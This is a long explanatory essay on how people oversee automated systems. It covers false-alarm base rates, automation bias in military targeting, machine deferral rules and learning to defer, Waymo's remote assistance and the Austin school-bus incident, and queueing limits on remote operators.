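Few firms can afford to have a person examine every decision, so they use software to flag suspicious ones. If errors are rare, most of the flagged decisions will be correct, even when the software is very accurate.

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is wrong. A check detects 99% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct decisions. In a million decisions:

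- 100 are wrong, and the check raises an alarm on 99 of them.
- 999,900 are right, and the check raises an alarm on 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general, if *e* is the error rate, *D* the share of errors the check detects and *A* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

e·D / (e·D + (1 − e)·A)

Somebody who spends ten seconds on each alarm will work for 28 hours to find 99 errors, or 17 minutes per error. Dismissing every alarm without reading it will be right 99% of the time, so it's not surprising that people start to do that.

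A more sensitive check hardly helps, because detecting all 100 errors instead of 99 would leave the share of real alarms at about 1%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the share to about half. Engineers can also reach that share by running a second check on the decisions the first one flags. If the second check is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 98 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain, but one more error is missed.

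That independence is easy to lose. At Citigroup, the field that should have shown the basket's value and the warning about its total were separate safeguards, but both failed because market data was missing.

### Approving military targets

Approval is hardest for weapons because an attack is irreversible, a missed threat can be just as deadly, and the approver often sees only the machine's interpretation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, twice destroyed friendly aircraft.

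On 23 March a battery classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising general threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the screen showed an incoming ballistic missile and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The crew thought this was a preparatory step, but the system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers also gave it permission to fire, and it fired as soon as they were ready.

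The false-alarm calculation applies here too. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units. With so many chances for error, even a very low rate of misidentification could kill friendly crews. The board also found that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

In Gaza, the dispute is about how much officers checked the program's targets. In April 2024 the magazines *+972* and *Local Call* reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, the main check was whether the target was a man, and the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. That check would miss nearly every case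 in which the program had marked the wrong man.

The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike. The two sides disagree about what analysts did in practice, and a written duty to verify cannot settle that. Records of how long each approval took and how often analysts rejected a target would be better evidence.

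The role of AI is also unclear in the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security describes munitions evidence pointing to American Tomahawk missiles and cites press reports that a preliminary US inquiry blamed outdated target data.

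American forces used a targeting system called Maven in the war on Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, in a talk quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, said that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to attack each target, and proposed ways to carry out the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven reduced hours or days of planning to minutes.

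Accounts of what went wrong differ in emphasis. Semafor's sources blamed people, while Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) writes that, according to Bloomberg, officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI, old imagery and staffing cuts among the causes. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. That would be consistent with American doctrine, under which commanders decide whether to strike, as The Decoder explains.

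These accounts are compatible, because a person can approve a target that software recommended from an outdated database. Semafor notes that public information showed a school there and newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to object. A second check by a person or a program adds little protection if it relies on the same data.

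The targeting platform may also have contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency", according to a CNN report relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the alerts were soft blocks, and they failed as Citigroup's did. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. Until the findings are public, outsiders can't say who approved the target, what they saw or how long they had.

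### What helps an approver

Telling people to verify an automated aid's instructions does little to stop them from following wrong ones. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no measurable difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. Students who were told in training that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31 of the six wrong ones on average, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 among students with ordinary training. Only training that explained errors of omission and commission helped, reducing the average to 2.59, but it did not reduce the number of unannounced events that students missed.

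Explanations from the machine do not reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm caused by biased advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. According to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A map with the school marked on it would be easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning.

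**Judging first.** *Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on a machine when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. This protects them only partly, since the doctors that Chanda and colleagues studied all answered first, and many still gave up correct answers when the citations looked convincing. Kahn and colleagues gave people seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft, then showed them advice. In the easier rounds, members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9% of the trials analysed. West Point cadets changed their answers less often than the public, and changed them nearly twice as often for advisers described as well tested as for those still in testing. The researchers credit military training, but the cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52%, so they needed advice less.

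Whether people judge before or after seeing the AI's opinion may matter less than whether they form a view at all. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Judging first also takes time, so it suits large orders and planned strikes better than decisions that must be made in a second. Trading software could ask for the expected total separately and compare it with the order's actual total. If the Citigroup trader had entered "$58 million", the software could have rejected the $444 billion basket even if no one had noticed the difference.

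**Fewer, ranked alerts.** The evidence for ranking and grouping alerts comes mainly from failures. In May 2018, Citigroup's monitoring software listed alerts in sequence, not by size or urgency. Staff dealt with a rejected order to buy shares but didn't see the alert for the matching sell order until the market had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million. Its internal review recommended ranking alerts by value. In 2022, a ranked list would have put the basket's total first, and grouping would have reduced hundreds of similar messages to a few lines.

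Filtering out alerts is risky if the filter doesn't account for what is at stake. Citigroup's second monitoring team saw only eight of 234 suspension alerts, which made its screen nearly useless. A better filter would add up related alerts before hiding any, because a hundred modest orders from one trader can matter more than one large order.

**Planted test cases.** Airport security software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, partly because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people in their experiment missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted cases make targets less rare and also counter the vigilance decrement, which is the tendency to detect less the longer one watches.

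In the earlier example, adding about 1,000 planted errors to the 10,098 alarms would raise the share of alarms worth acting on from 1% to 10%. It would also let the firm measure how often its staff catch errors, which it can't easily learn from 99 real ones spread over a million decisions. A planted order could reach the market, or a planted target could reach a weapon, so the software must be unable to carry out a test case even if a person approves it.

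Requiring people to give a reason for a decision can make them more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. But when only one choice requires a written reason, the extra effort discourages people from making that choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work.

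Traders are more likely to stop and read a warning if they must write a reason before overriding it, but requiring analysts to write a reason before rejecting a machine's target makes them more likely to accept the target. Designers should therefore require a reason for the more dangerous choice, which in targeting is usually approving the strike. Somebody also has to read the reasons, or people will soon type the same few words every time.

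## How a machine decides to ask a person

A person who approves every decision spends most of their attention on decisions that were already right. A system can instead send the person only the cases it is likely to get wrong, which engineers call deferral. This works if the system can identify those cases and the person decides them correctly.

### When asking is worth the cost

A system that defers goes through four steps:

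1. It estimates the chance that its best action is wrong.
2. It multiplies that chance by the harm a wrong action would do.
3. It works out the expected cost of asking, including the delay and the chance that the person is wrong too.
4. It asks if acting alone has the higher expected cost.

Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *q* the chance that the person's answer is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong action, and *c* the cost of asking. The system should ask when

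p·L > q·L + c, or p > q + c/L

In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule for when a machine reading printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing.

Suppose a driverless taxi is behind a stationary van and can't tell whether the van is about to move off. Each second of delay counts as a penalty of 1, and a wrong move as a penalty of 500. A remote agent takes 10 seconds to answer, the agent's time adds a penalty of 5, and agents are wrong 2% of the time. The car should ask if its own chance of error is above 0.02 + 15/500, or 5%. If its software estimates that chance at 8%, going ahead has an expected penalty of 40 and asking has one of 25, so it should ask. At 3%, going ahead has an expected penalty of only 15, so it should go.

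The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Case | L | q | c | Ask if the machine's chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 500 | 2% | 15 | 5% |
| The answer takes a minute | 500 | 2% | 65 | 15% |
| The person is less reliable | 500 | 10% | 15 | 13% |
| A wrong move would injure somebody | 50,000 | 2% | 15 | 2.03% |

When a mistake would be very serious, the delay hardly matters, and the threshold for asking falls almost to the person's own error rate but can't go below it. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the person 2%, asking makes mistakes more likely, however much is at stake.

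In the second row, where answers are slow, a car that is 8% unsure goes ahead without help under the rule. Designers can avoid this by giving the system a third choice, such as staying where it is, and having it pick the option with the lowest expected loss. The third choice is also the only safe one when the answer can't arrive within the time budget.

The rule depends on a good estimate of *p*, and neural networks often supply a poor one. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that modern networks were typically more confident than their accuracy justified. Adjusting their outputs with a single number, fitted on separate data, removed most of the excess confidence. But that number is fitted on familiar data, so a network can still be confidently wrong about something new. For example, the Waymo cars that failed to recognise closed freeway lanes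 had nothing to trigger a request for help.

### Learning where people do better

If a machine asks for help whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold, the rule doesn't account for the person being better at some tasks than others. Suppose a system handles 1,000 blurred images and 1,000 hand signals, and a person has time for only half the cases.

| Kind of case | Machine's error rate | Person's error rate |
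|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | 10% | 15% |
| Hand signals | 6% | 1% |

Working alone, the machine makes 160 errors. If it defers its hardest cases, the blurred images, to a person, the total rises to 210 because the person makes even more errors on them. Deferring the hand signals instead lowers the total to 110.

Learning to defer trains a model to make this distinction. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and Mozannar and Sontag gave it a widely used form in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The training data contain the correct answer to each case and the answer a person gave. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer", and its probabilities for all of them add up to one. Training minimises

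−log P(correct answer) − [person was right]·log P(defer)

where the bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases the person got right. Because the probabilities share a fixed total, the two terms compete. With enough data, "defer" gets the highest probability exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer is.

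For example, suppose that for one type of case the person is right 95% of the time and the model's best answer is right 80% of the time. A fully trained model gives "defer" a probability of 0.95/1.95, or 49%, and its best answer 0.80/1.95, or 41%, so it defers. This version doesn't account for the burden of asking, but a designer can add a penalty for deferring.

A model can be right to defer to a person even if its estimate of that person's accuracy is wrong. The estimate is the model's "defer" probability divided by one minus that probability. Training does not keep the "defer" probability below a half, so the estimate can exceed 100%, as Verma and Nalisnick pointed out in 2022. They proposed a different arrangement of the model's outputs to prevent this.

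Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to trust a diagnostic AI's score and when to leave the case to a doctor. On British breast-screening records, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual system of two readers and an arbitrator, missed no more cancers and cut the doctors' workload by 66%. The researchers tested CoDoC on old cases, so the study doesn't show how doctors would behave if they received only the cases it left to them.

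Learning to defer also requires many records of people's answers, including on cases where the machine needed no help. Once a system is running, it collects answers only on the cases it defers. If the staff change, or get worse at a task they now rarely do, the model will keep deferring based on how well people performed in its training data.

### Keeping the right option on the list

Conformal prediction produces a list of plausible answers and controls how often the list includes the right one, rather than estimating the chance that a single answer is right. The machine acts on its own if the list has only one answer and asks a person if it has several.

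Suppose engineers have 99 past situations in which they know the right action. They record the probability the model gave to the right action in each one and sort the 99 figures from lowest to highest. To keep the right action on the robot's list of possible actions at least 90% of the time, they use the tenth-lowest figure as the cutoff. If that figure is 0.12, the robot's list in each new situation includes every action with a probability of at least 0.12.

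The guarantee requires that the new situation be drawn from the same source as the old ones. The figure for its right action is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest and missing the cutoff. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists and therefore more questions.

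*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this to language models in KnowNo, a robot planner from Princeton University and Google DeepMind. In one example, a robot was told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model wrote several possible next steps, and the software added "an option not listed here". The model then gave each option a probability. With a cutoff of 0.12, the plastic bowl at 0.48 and the metal one at 0.41 would both stay on the list, so the robot would ask which to use.

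In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo completed tasks at about the rate its users had set, with 10 to 24% less human help than the methods the researchers compared it with. The guaranteed rate assumes that the person always picks the right option when asked. It is also an average, so a robot that meets a 90% target could be right 99% of the time in tidy kitchens and 60% of the time in cluttered ones. The guarantee may not hold if the robot is moved to a different kind of kitchen.

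KnowNo chose from a short list of steps written in words, and separate software carried them out. Many robots of 2025 and 2026 use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, so there is often no list of steps to narrow down. Some systems still include a planner that can ask a person a question. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, pairs a model that plans in ordinary language with another that moves the robot.

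Researchers have turned to predicting failures in a robot's movements while it is working. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, uses the internal signals of a vision-language-action model to score how likely the current attempt is to fail. Conformal prediction then sets the score at which the robot should stop or call for help. The threshold applies to the whole attempt because a robot that checks itself many times a second has many chances to raise a false alarm.

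### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo has not published its thresholds, but it has described how its cars request help. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a car sends a request when more context might help in an ambiguous situation, even if its automated driving system "can confidently proceed". Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checks on whether the car is empty or clean. The system matches each request with an available agent certified for that type of task.

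The agent sees live video from the cameras outside the car and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind both. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes three ways in which the agent can influence the route:

- answer a question about the scene, such as which lane a strange arrangement of cones is meant to close;
- tell the car to use a particular lane;
- draw a path for the car to consider, in the most complex cases.

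In one example of a drawn path, a Waymo car met a lorry on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars don't normally cross private driveways, but the agent suggested using one to make room for the lorry. The software already had the driveway's location, but it wasn't permitted to put clearing the street ahead of an ordinary rule.

Other companies divide the work differently. Motional's vehicle sends its own plan with the request, and the agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a congested pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle is not normally permitted to make. Approving a plan is quicker than drawing one, but it exposes the agent to the automation bias that affects anyone who reviews a machine's proposal.

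Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. They can do this because the car keeps watching and planning while it waits, and the scene keeps changing. A stopped van may drive off, or a closer view may show that it is empty. Asking early therefore barely inconveniences the passenger, which lowers *c* and justifies a low threshold. If the car still needs an answer, the agent has already started on it.

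Waymo uses the same fact to argue that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. None of the seven companies would tell Senator Markey's office how often their vehicles requested help or how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo has a point about the number of requests, but the figure for changed plans would exclude requests the car had already resolved on its own, and it would show how much the cars rely on people.

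The car can delay or reject a suggested path, and may stop if it finds no safe way forward. If remote advice can't get it moving again, Waymo sends staff to collect it, which can take too long in an emergency. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

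Waymo refers collisions to a specialist team. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car had braked without human help. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This matches Waymo's description of how its cars and agents divide the work.

### The school bus in Austin

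In the Austin school-bus incident of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car sent a sensible question to a person and received the wrong answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the bus had stopped at about 7:55 on a clear morning on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction and no central barrier. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

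Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent its question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane beside it. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on, followed by the car behind it.

Senator Markey's office contrasted the incident with the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and asked whether the agent held a US driving licence or had seen an outdated scene. The agent probably did hold a US licence, because they were in Michigan and Waymo's overseas agents work in the Philippines. An outdated picture is also a weak explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the stop arms were still out when it left. The picture would have to have been taken before the car stopped.

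Waymo says in its letter that its system "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", but the agent in Austin answered a factual question and did not suggest a path. The lane past the bus may well have been clear, in which case a collision check would not have found a problem.

Even so, the software could have given the answer less weight. Suppose the car had put the chance that the signals were active at 80%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time in either direction. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals were active after a "No" is

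(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for it to finish, the car should move only when the chance that the bus is loading is below 1%. One "No" leaves the chance far above that. A second "No", from an agent who hadn't seen the first, would lower it to about 1.1%, still just above the threshold. Even if the car had initially put the chance at 50%, it should wait after a single "No", because the chance would still be 5%.

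These figures are invented, but one error really is worse than the other. A wrong "No" sent the empty car past children, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting until the bus left. A system can allow for this by accepting "Yes" from one agent but requiring more evidence for "No", such as a second agent's answer or another check of the stop arms.

Investigators have not said why the agent answered "No". The bus may have looked parked, since traffic was passing on both sides. The agent could have rewound the video to check, but Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them some reason to hurry. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The article reports that Waymo was running tests with school buses to learn more about their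 light patterns, which suggests that the company did not see the agent as the whole problem.

Waymo's December 2025 recall was meant to fix how its cars behaved around school buses, but the software update corrected a different fault, in which cars moved off to avoid impeding the bus. It could not stop a car from acting on a wrong answer. NHTSA records that Waymo had installed the update in every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks before the incident.

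More incidents followed. The NTSB added one from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars on 6 November. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Wrong answers from agents may account for only some of the later incidents.

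Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations depend on somebody noticing the violation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman points out that most of the known cases come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Human drivers commit the great majority of Austin's thousands of violations, but they also do nearly all the driving. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at avoiding violations. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, and its recommendations will not be binding.

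### Turning answers into training data

Engineers can also learn from each answer what the machine should have done. Motional told Senator Markey that paths its agents have reviewed can become training data and reduce the need for help. Robotics researchers have studied how robots can learn from people in this way since about 2010, and found it difficult because a robot's own mistakes put it in situations its teachers never encountered.

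The simplest way to train a robot is to have it imitate recordings of a person doing the task. Suppose it makes a mistake in one step out of every 1,000. A mistake puts it in a situation the recordings don't cover, so it may go on making mistakes until the task ends. If it does, the expected number of bad steps in a task of *T* steps with an error rate of ε is roughly ε·T²/2, or about 5 for 100 steps. If the robot could recover at once, the expected number would be ε·T, or 0.1.

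DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", teaches recovery. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011:

1. Train the robot on recordings of a person.
2. Let the robot act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the person say what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to the data, train again and repeat.

In a racing game, a program trained this way stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. A program that learned only from recordings of a person's driving kept falling off, no matter how many recordings it had.

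Labelling every moment is tedious, and people are bad at saying how they would have steered when they weren't driving. In HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues, 2019), the person watches and takes over when things go wrong, and only those stretches become new training data. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot request the takeover when a situation looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. It sets its thresholds to fit how much help the person can give, so the deferral rule also determines what the robot learns.

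An intervention is also evidence that the robot had just made a mistake. In training, Sirius (Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives very little weight to what the robot did just before the intervention and extra weight to what the person did. Its success rates were 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than those of the best earlier methods.

A robot that copies corrections learns to do the task only about as well as the person who corrects it. Newer methods therefore combine corrections with reinforcement learning, in which the robot also learns from whether its own attempts succeed. Luo, Xu and colleagues reported one such system, HIL-SERL, in *Science Robotics* in 2025. Their robots learned tasks such as fitting a memory module into a computer's circuit board, with a person stepping in during training. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, they succeeded nearly every time.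 On average, they succeeded twice as often and worked 1.8 times as fast as robots trained by imitation on a similar amount of human help.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained a large vision-language-action model, π*0.6, on demonstrations, corrections by people who took over remotely, and the robot's own successes and failures. On the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry, adding the corrections and the robot's own practice more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These figures don't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the practice.

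Driverless-car companies have published much less. Waymo says improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it does not give a number or say how much its agents' answers contributed.

Wrong answers can become training data too. If Waymo had added the Austin exchange to its data unchecked, it would have trained the software to treat a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as having no active signals. May Mobility reviews its database of remote sessions to find ones that agents could have handled better, and turns those into simulations for training staff. The same review could keep bad answers out of the software's training data.

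Checking agents' answers does not catch cases where the machine should have requested help but didn't. If a car drives between the cones into a closed lane without sending a request, no agent corrects it. Engineers have to find such cases some other way, for example by searching recorded drives or reading complaints, and label them by hand.

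## One person serving many machines

Waymo's cars can send requests for help early and often only if a remote agent is usually free to answer. A company with one agent for every car would always have someone free, but it would save nothing on drivers. The saving comes from sharing each agent among many machines, and it lasts only while few of the machines need help at once.

### The fan-out formula

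In robotics, *fan-out* is the number of machines that one person can run effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich derived it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is roughly how long a person then needs to get it working well again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

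If a robot works alone for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of attention, one person can serve nine other robots before the first needs help again, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, is ten. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so a driver can manage only one.

Engineers can raise fan-out by making robots more capable or by making interactions quicker, but improving one may worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator would have less free time. A robot also needs attention less often if it moves more slowly, so a high fan-out doesn't mean a system gets much done.

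### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but it tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood suggested in *Fan-out* that each interaction has at least four parts: choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two take longer with more robots. If running ten robots lengthens each interaction from 60 seconds to 90, the fan-out in the example drops from ten to seven. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that adding robots brought little benefit beyond about eight in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, but that some tasks have no such plateau.

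Neglect time is hard to measure too. Olsen and Wood first left simulated robots alone and timed how long they kept making progress, but people actually left the robots alone for much less time. They redirected robots heading for a dead end, and often gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long the robot can manage by itself and how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common formulas for fan-out both overestimated it. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the more the person misjudges that ability, the further the real fan-out falls below the limit.

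The formula also leaves out the time that machines spend waiting for a person. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. A drone in trouble waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another drone, 82 seconds while the operator worked on that drone's problem, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that anything was wrong.

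Cummings and Mitchell added the first and last of these waits to the interaction time in the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example of the ten robots, an average wait of two minutes would cut the fan-out from ten to four. In the experiment, including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator. The drop was smallest with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators whose software recommended changes to the schedule became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected their drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

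A machine that requests help automatically can remove the longest of these delays, because nobody has to notice the problem. Waymo's agents don't watch particular cars, and Tesla's letter to Senator Markey describes operators who monitor a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. This is a large part of why one person can now serve dozens of cars, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help.

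### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Waymo has said only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Assuming each request takes an agent 20 seconds, one agent can answer three requests a minute, and 70 agents can answer 210.

If all 3,000 cars are on the road, the agents can keep up as long as each car sends no more than one request every 14 minutes or so. The fan-out formula gives the same limit, since 14 minutes of neglect time divided by 20 seconds, plus one, is 43 cars per agent. If requests come more often, the queue grows without limit. At one request per car every five minutes, 600 requests arrive each minute and the agents clear 210, so the backlog grows by 390 a minute.

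In practice the queue would eventually stop growing, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. Each car would end up driving for five minutes and then waiting about nine for an answer, so almost two-thirds of the cars would be waiting or getting help at any moment.

Waits grow well before the agents reach their limit, because requests don't arrive evenly. Suppose a chance cluster leaves 100 requests unanswered. If ordinary requests take up 90% of the agents' time, the agents can clear 21 extra requests a minute and finish the backlog in about five minutes. At 95% it takes about ten minutes, and at 99% about 48, by which time another cluster has probably arrived.

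The table applies standard queueing formulas to requests that arrive independently and take 20 seconds on average, some much longer than others. It compares the shared team of 70 with one equally busy agent. The formulas don't account for the fact that waiting cars send no new requests, so they somewhat overstate the single agent's longest waits for a small fleet.

| Share of agents' time in use | Each Waymo car asks every | Average wait, one agent alone | Average wait, 70 agents sharing |
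|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 minutes | 20 seconds | practically none |
| 80% | 18 minutes | 1 minute 20 seconds | less than 0.1 seconds |
| 90% | 16 minutes | 3 minutes | about 1 second |
| 95% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 3 seconds |

Sharing agents helps a great deal, because when one is busy another is usually free. The danger is that with a large team, delays appear with little warning. A manager would see almost no waiting at 90%, but at 99%, when each car needs help only slightly more often, the average wait reaches 26 seconds.

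Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Operators would stay below that level only if each Waymo car requested help no more than about once every 20 minutes.

These estimates simplify Waymo's system. Many of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment, and the software resolves most questions before an agent answers, so the real load is lighter. But the 70 include the collision team, and each agent can handle only certain types of request, so not all 70 are available for every question.

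The most important simplification is that requests arrive independently. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. In their model, a car that predicts trouble ahead reports its situation to the centre, where software simulates several ways the scene could develop. A different person then gives instructions for each scenario, so the car has instructions ready whichever one occurs. Larger batches cover more possibilities but occupy more people at once.

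Daw and colleagues calculated how many people the centre needs to keep the chance of overload acceptably low. They concluded that such a centre would still be substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in each car. In their analysis, however, each batch of requests comes from one car. A flood or a power cut can produce a batch from a whole city, and the average request rate does not indicate how large that batch might be.

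### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car would sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for delayed answers.

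More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA) in its account of a March 2026 hearing held by city supervisors. Fortune had put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so the 1,500 may count stops rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

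Waymo told the hearing that the surge that kept its cars waiting had also delayed answers on its hotline for police and firefighters. In one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

The number of dark signals doesn't explain the backlog by itself. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a 20-second answer, 70 agents could have answered them in 33 minutes. Waymo has not said how many agents were on duty that day or how long each request took. Either the requests arrived in a very short burst, they took much longer than 20 seconds each, or too few agents could handle them.

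A long wait can also create new requests for help, which doesn't happen in an ordinary queue. If 1,000 cars request help within the same few seconds, the last one waits nearly five minutes. A car that stands in a junction for that long blocks the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymo cars that then need help too.

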